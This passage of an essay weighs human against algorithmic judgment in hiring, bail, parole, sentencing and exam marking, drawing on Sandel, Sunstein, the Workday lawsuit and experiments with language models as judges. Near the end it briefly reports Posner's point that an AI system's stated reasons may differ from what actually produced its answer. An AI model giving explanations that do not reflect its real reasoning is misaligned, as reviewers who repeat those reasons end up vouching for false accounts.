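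But an audit finds only what the auditor looks for, and Narayanan complains that companies selling hiring software have let outsiders check it for bias but never for whether it works. He cites journalists who tested a program that scored job candidates on video. The same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the speaker. A program like that could pass a racial bias audit and still reject good applicants for no reason.

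### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California is testing how much outsiders can find out about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at firms using its screening tools and every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have been a proxy for his race. They also say Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which would mean using past hiring decisions as labels. Workday disputes this, according to a report by the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

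Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intentionally discriminated but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This is the appeal to objectivity that Sandel described, and it does not answer the complaint about proxies, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications.

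The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent whole classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that recruiters at each employer made the decisions and that there is "no evidence" its AI scored or ranked most of those people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contains no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

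If Workday's description is right, the case weakens the argument that algorithms are easy to audit. After more than three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about whether the software scored most of these applicants. Leaving age out of the data may also have removed information an auditor would need. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences whether or not the employer had switched on the disputed features. This proves little either way, since employers using Workday made only about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. Comparing success rates by race and age would be far more useful.

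### Do decision-makers believe the score?

Sandel's claim about credibility is relevant to Workday's defence that recruiters make the decisions. If scores carry the authority of science, as he claims, we would expect people to defer to them. And if recruiters mostly follow a ranking, it matters little who has the final say.

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. The best recent evidence comes from an experiment in four Utah counties, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Triage Score*. The experiment studied the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history and recommends whether to release them without cash bail. The researchers decided at random which defendants' assessments the judges would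 see, and examined 9,855 cases.

When the assessment recommended release, judges who saw it released the defendant without cash bail in about 28 per cent of cases, against about 20 per cent in comparable cases where they did not see it. Seeing the score made judges somewhat more lenient, which shows that its credibility can work in a defendant's favour, but they still rejected the recommendation nearly three times out of four. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when a risk score was introduced and then came to rely on it less.

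In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 participants chose job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With advice from a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, *BiasLab* reports. This strongly supports Sandel, because the advice biased the choices of people who had not shown a bias. But the experiment does not establish that they deferred because the advice seemed scientific. They might have followed a confident colleague just as readily. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice, telling some people it came from a computer and others that it came from a person.

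Judges have reasons to resist that these participants lacked. They are used to exercising authority, they answer for it if a released defendant commits a crime, and they have aims besides predicting crime, such as punishment. A recruiter with an afternoon to read 400 applications is probably more like the participants than like a judge. Sandel applied his claim to AI in general, but the evidence supports it better for hiring than for the courts.

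A score can also seem objective to people who never use it. Narayanan suggests that hiring software helps employers avoid admitting that they do not know how to pick good staff, and that it can serve as a legal defence. An override rate would not detect this effect, since a recruiter might ignore the score while the company cites it to a rejected applicant. Imai and colleagues discuss a subtler mistake. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but courts often treat a high score as a recommendation to impose bail. The score does not show whether bail would prevent the crime. A court that reads it that way gives it more authority than its makers' statistics support, even if the data behind it is free of racial bias.

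## Whether some decisions need human judgment

Sandel's hardest question, which he raised in the Harvard Gazette in 2020, is whether machines can "outthink us" or whether "certain elements of human judgment" are indispensable. Better data and more careful courts would not answer it. His question combines two separate ones, who gets the right answer more often and who ought to decide. Even if a pollster could forecast elections perfectly, we would still want people to vote.

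AI has become much more accurate since 2020. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and Harvard Magazine has reported a Harvard study in which AI outperformed doctors on emergency room tasks. But these are questions with a correct answer, since a proof is either valid or not and a patient either has the disease or doesn't. A parole board can find out later whether a prisoner it released committed another crime, but it can't check in the same way whether the risk was worth taking.

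### Four reasons to keep a person

The most familiar reason for keeping human judgment is that people notice details missing from the data. At Chautauqua in July 2020, a participant told Sandel that parole software would have too much to take into account, including how well trained the officers are, what programmes the jail offers and whether the inmate has a family, according to The Chautauquan Daily. Sandel's phrase "elements of human judgment" could refer to this ability, but the participant made the argument, not Sandel. A later system may have the missing facts, which would weaken the argument.

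Someone who decides another person's fate should be able to give reasons and take the blame. Sandel came close to saying this in October 2025, when he complained that officials who said they were "following the science" in the pandemic were evading responsibility. He was talking about decisions such as school closures, so applying his point to judges is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Some people want a human to judge them, whatever the verdict. When Sandel recorded a BBC debate at LSE in July 2019, the university's event page included the question of whether people would rather have a person or a machine judge them (LSE, 2019), though the organisers may have written it. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, goes further and worries that law could become "inhuman" if it is left to systems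 that lack conscious experience.

Sandel is much clearer about self-government. In *Michael Sandel*, an interview with the Spanish magazine Telos, he said, much as he did to Acemoglu, that citizens should decide the ends AI serves. This is the only one of the four reasons that he states outright in connection with AI. It is also the least useful for deciding whether software may rule on a single prisoner's case, since citizens could vote to allow it.

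### Parole and the judge's lunch

Sandel asked the Chautauqua participants who had accepted predictive policing whether they would also use AI to help decide parole by predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. A few would, provided the parole board also used other evidence. Sandel's remark that the algorithm "doesn't eat lunch" gave them an argument for using it, and echoes a famous study.

In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to its earlier level after the break.

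Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last in each group. Those prisoners won 15 per cent of the time, and prisoners with lawyers 35 per cent. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained when they took into account whether prisoners had lawyers. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and refusals about 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the decline even if hunger had no effect.

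The study therefore found a real pattern in the timing of rulings but did not establish that food caused it. A swing from 65 per cent to nearly zero would be a very large effect for hunger to have. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a light-hearted case for AI judges, still retells the story and adds that an AI judge does not get hungry.

### Sunstein's case against noise

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a better argument, based on noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Bias, by contrast, is error in a consistent direction. He presented this work, done with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, in a talk recorded by the University of Oxford in 2020. Their project began at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same clients. Their book *Noise* (2021) reports a median difference of 55 per cent between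 two underwriters' premiums, about five times what the executives had expected.

Sunstein distinguished several kinds of noise. Occasion noise occurs when, for example, a judge is more lenient the day after his football team wins, and the lunch effect would belong here. Level noise occurs when one judge is harsher than another across the board. He said the largest part is pattern noise, as when one judge is tough on car theft and relaxed about financial crime while a colleague is the reverse. Even without the lunch effect, a defendant's sentence would still depend on which judge heard the case.

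Noise and bias both add to error. If we measure error as the average squared distance from the right answer, then:

error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average miss, noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, and error is the average squared miss. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months and three judges give 18, 24 and 30. Their bias is zero and their error is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3, or 24. A program that always gives 28 months has no noise and a bias of 4, so its error is 16 and it does better than the judges. A program that always gives 30 has an error of 36 and does worse. Sunstein acknowledged that a "really dumb" algorithm can be free of noise and still inferior to people.

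His best evidence was about bail. An algorithm could cut crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, he said, or cut the jail population by up to 42 per cent without more crime. These figures match *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions using New York City records. "Crime" there mainly meant failing to appear in court, and the simulation did not test the algorithm in working courts. But even a fraction of the gain would keep many people out of jail, and anyone who prefers human judges has to address that.

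### What a human decision might be worth

The philosopher Ruth Chang, replying to Sunstein at the same event, doubted that noise can be separated from moral judgment. If you refuse to let your teenager stay out late during a COVID-19 surge and agree three weeks later when cases have fallen, you have answered the same request differently, but that isn't noise. Somebody has to decide which differences matter before calling two cases alike. Chang added that a good judge at a bail hearing considers more than the risk of flight or crime. A defendant who has informed on his gang may be in danger on the street, and a show of trust from someone in authority may change his life.

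Her point is right, but it doesn't justify most of the variation Sunstein describes. If two judges with the same file would give a car thief very different sentences, the difference comes from the judges. They might have a serious moral disagreement, but the thief's sentence still depends on which judge he gets by chance.

John Tasioulas, who chaired the event and directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, defends human decision-making on other grounds. Introducing Sunstein, he asked whether leaving tough decisions to machines would undermine "reciprocity and solidarity amongst citizens", even if the outcomes were just. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argued that a patient with suspected cancer mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to care whether it comes from a person or a program. But he thought a robot judge would sacrifice something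 important even if its sentences were less biased and less noisy. A human judge can explain the decision, take responsibility for it and stand before the defendant as a fellow citizen subject to the same law.

This is the fullest defence of the wish to face a human being, and it works better for some rulings than for others. A criminal sentence expresses blame, and it makes sense to want blame from someone who understands what it is to do wrong. Bail is much closer to diagnosis, because the defendant has not been convicted and the court is largely forecasting. If software would safely release a defendant whom a human judge would jail, leaving the decision to the judge means that the defendant spends weeks in a cell for the sake of everyone else's solidarity. Parole falls between sentencing and bail.

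### Language models on the bench

Experiments with large language models have begun to show how machine judges would differ from human ones. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like the model.

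In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the work, Posner and Saran (2025) describe attempts to make the model less formalist, including telling it outright to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that judging may need "a distinctly human form of judgment", although Anthropic's Claude drafted the text and the two researchers only lightly edited it. The draft praised AI for cases that call for strict rules, and the researchers added that they doubted there are many such cases.

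The experiment supports human judgment less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Mercy for a driver who speeds to get a child to hospital is a response to the circumstances of the offence, but a war criminal's likeable portrayal has little to do with whether a lower court applied the law correctly, so the judges' sensitivity to it may have been a bias. Posner's case for human judges relies on the comparison with students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He also described a later experiment on which state's law governs a dispute, in which human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong while the AI models made no mistakes.

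*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* supports Sunstein more directly. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. Averaging is a reasonable way to cancel out noise, but it treats any bias the judges share as correct.

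Sunstein also said that algorithms eliminate noise by definition. This holds for a fixed formula but not for a chatbot, which can answer the same question differently each time. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models and found that their answers varied between runs. The models were less swayed than people by a person's prestige, but more inclined to think well of someone for being a victim. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that better legal arguments could sway every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. A judge ought to respond to good arguments, but if the quality of advocacy changes the result in otherwise identical cases, the richer side gains an advantage.

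A consistent judge can also repeat the same bias in every case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable to 26 models and to human participants. The models broadly agreed with the people, but their answers were more uniform and more favourable to governments and corporations. Some of a thousand human judges would lean the other way, but if every court used the same model, a citizen suing the government would face the same bias in each one.

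### Exams, marriages and the drive to mastery

In the 2019 debate, broadcast as an episode of BBC Radio 4's *The Public Philosopher*, Sandel asked students whether they would choose an algorithm over a human to mark their exam papers. According to the episode's description, he also asked how far faith in technology depends on "a mistrust of human subjectivity". In exam marking, some mistrust is justified. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated in 2018 that a candidate's chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given was about 96 per cent in mathematics but only 52 per cent in English language and literature.

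When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. It lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, and the government abandoned it within a week. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could do little to overcome that record. The unfairness came from the formula, which left out particulars about each pupil. A clerk applying it by hand would have been just as unfair, and a program that marked each pupil's own essay well would have avoided the problem.

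The BBC debate also covered whether people would trust an app to choose their life partner, and in 2024 Sandel asked whether they would trust such an app more than their mother. Students discussed the question over dinner, the Harvard Gazette reported. Emmanuel Edwards chose his mother, arguing that trusting an app assumes love is rational. Chuchu Zhang wondered about an app with data on millions of successful couples. David Riveros García objected to giving software so much access to a person's inner life.

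Zhang's app may be hard to build. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel used machine learning on answers to more than 100 questions that people completed before speed dates. They could partly predict who would be choosy and who would be popular, but not which two people would particularly like each other. Better data might make that possible, but the couple should still decide, because the marriage is theirs and neither an app nor a mother has the authority to choose for them. The app and the mother can still be compared as advisers. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas slightly higher than those the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in his *New York Times* column. But Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested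 changed their moral advice when a question was reworded so that "yes" became "no". Such rewording is unlikely to change a mother's opinion of a fiancé, though her opinion may be wrong.

Sandel's deeper worry about such apps may come from *The Case against Perfection* (2007), in which he objects to parents designing their children's genes. He told Guimón (2024), in the El País interview *Michael J. Sandel*, that parents do not choose their children's qualities, and that this unpredictability is a source of unconditional love. Parents who specify a child's height or intelligence as they would a car's colour, he argued, turn parenthood into consumerism. He thinks that parents learn humility by accepting what they cannot control, and that society needs more humility. In a 2015 warning about the drive to mastery, reported by the Harvard Gazette, he extended this thought to "smart machines".

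The argument does not transfer easily to marriage. Sandel told Guimón that we choose our friends for qualities we find attractive, and the same is true of spouses. A mother who picks a son-in-law also leaves little to chance. The concern about the user's attitude may still apply, because somebody who expects an app to find a partner to specification may be less ready to accept the person they actually marry, though that would need evidence. An unpredictable child may teach a parent humility, but a prisoner learns nothing useful from an unpredictable judge, so in court the argument could even favour the machine.

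### What the science cannot decide

Sandel does not want people to give up control in general. He told both Guimón and Telos that there is something backwards about treating nature as ours to redesign and social and economic arrangements as fixed. On this view, leaving the direction of AI to specialists is a form of technocracy.

Sandel makes the same objection in his remarks on the pandemic and on economics, which he told Prospect is too often taught "as if it were a value-neutral science". A parole board could evade a value judgment in a similar way by relying on an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates that a prisoner has a 20 per cent chance of committing another violent crime. If the board released five such prisoners, on average one would do so. The board would still have to decide whether to accept that in return for the liberty of the other four, and a member who says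 "I'm just following the score" has made a political choice without defending it.

But a legislature could debate the matter openly, set the limit at 10 per cent and have software apply it to every prisoner. Citizens would then have made the political judgment, and the software would only carry it out. If self-government were Sandel's only concern, he would have little reason to object. To insist that a person decide each case, he would need one of the other reasons, and he has not clearly committed himself to any of them in his reported remarks on AI.

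### Does human review help?

Many people would compromise by having the machine recommend and a person decide. The retired British judge Lord Sumption holds roughly this view. He accepts AI for summarising material but not for judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. In the United States, a federal appeals court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

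How much a reviewer adds depends on what she can do. To catch particulars the model missed, she needs time, information it lacked and permission to overrule it. To answer for the decision, she needs her own reasons for it. Posner said in his lecture that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so a reviewer who repeats them may be vouching for a false explanation. Human judges' published reasons can also differ from their motives, as Posner said, but a lawyer can at least challenge them. For close cases he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A tired official who approves every recommendation meets none of these requirements, and the experiments on hiring and bail suggest that some reviewers defer far more than others.

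The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee give final approval.

It also matters whether the decision-maker forms a view before seeing a draft. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award in South Africa in 1999 as a trainee lawyer. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to a clerk. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had accepted that the clerk would do substantial work under the arbitrator's direction. The arbitrator had also formed his view of the dispute before the draft existed. A judge who reads a machine's recommendation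 before forming her own view may never find out what she would have thought without it.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who also replied to Sunstein, described an alternative from the 1980s called critiquing systems, which were programs that checked whether an expert had considered all the relevant factors and other possible outcomes. A parole board could use one after reaching a provisional decision. The program might catch an oversight or an unusually harsh ruling, and the members would still have to think the case through and defend the result. This would address more of the four concerns than giving the board a recommendation before it decides. It would also lose most of the speed and savings that make automated justice attractive, since people would still have to decide every case.
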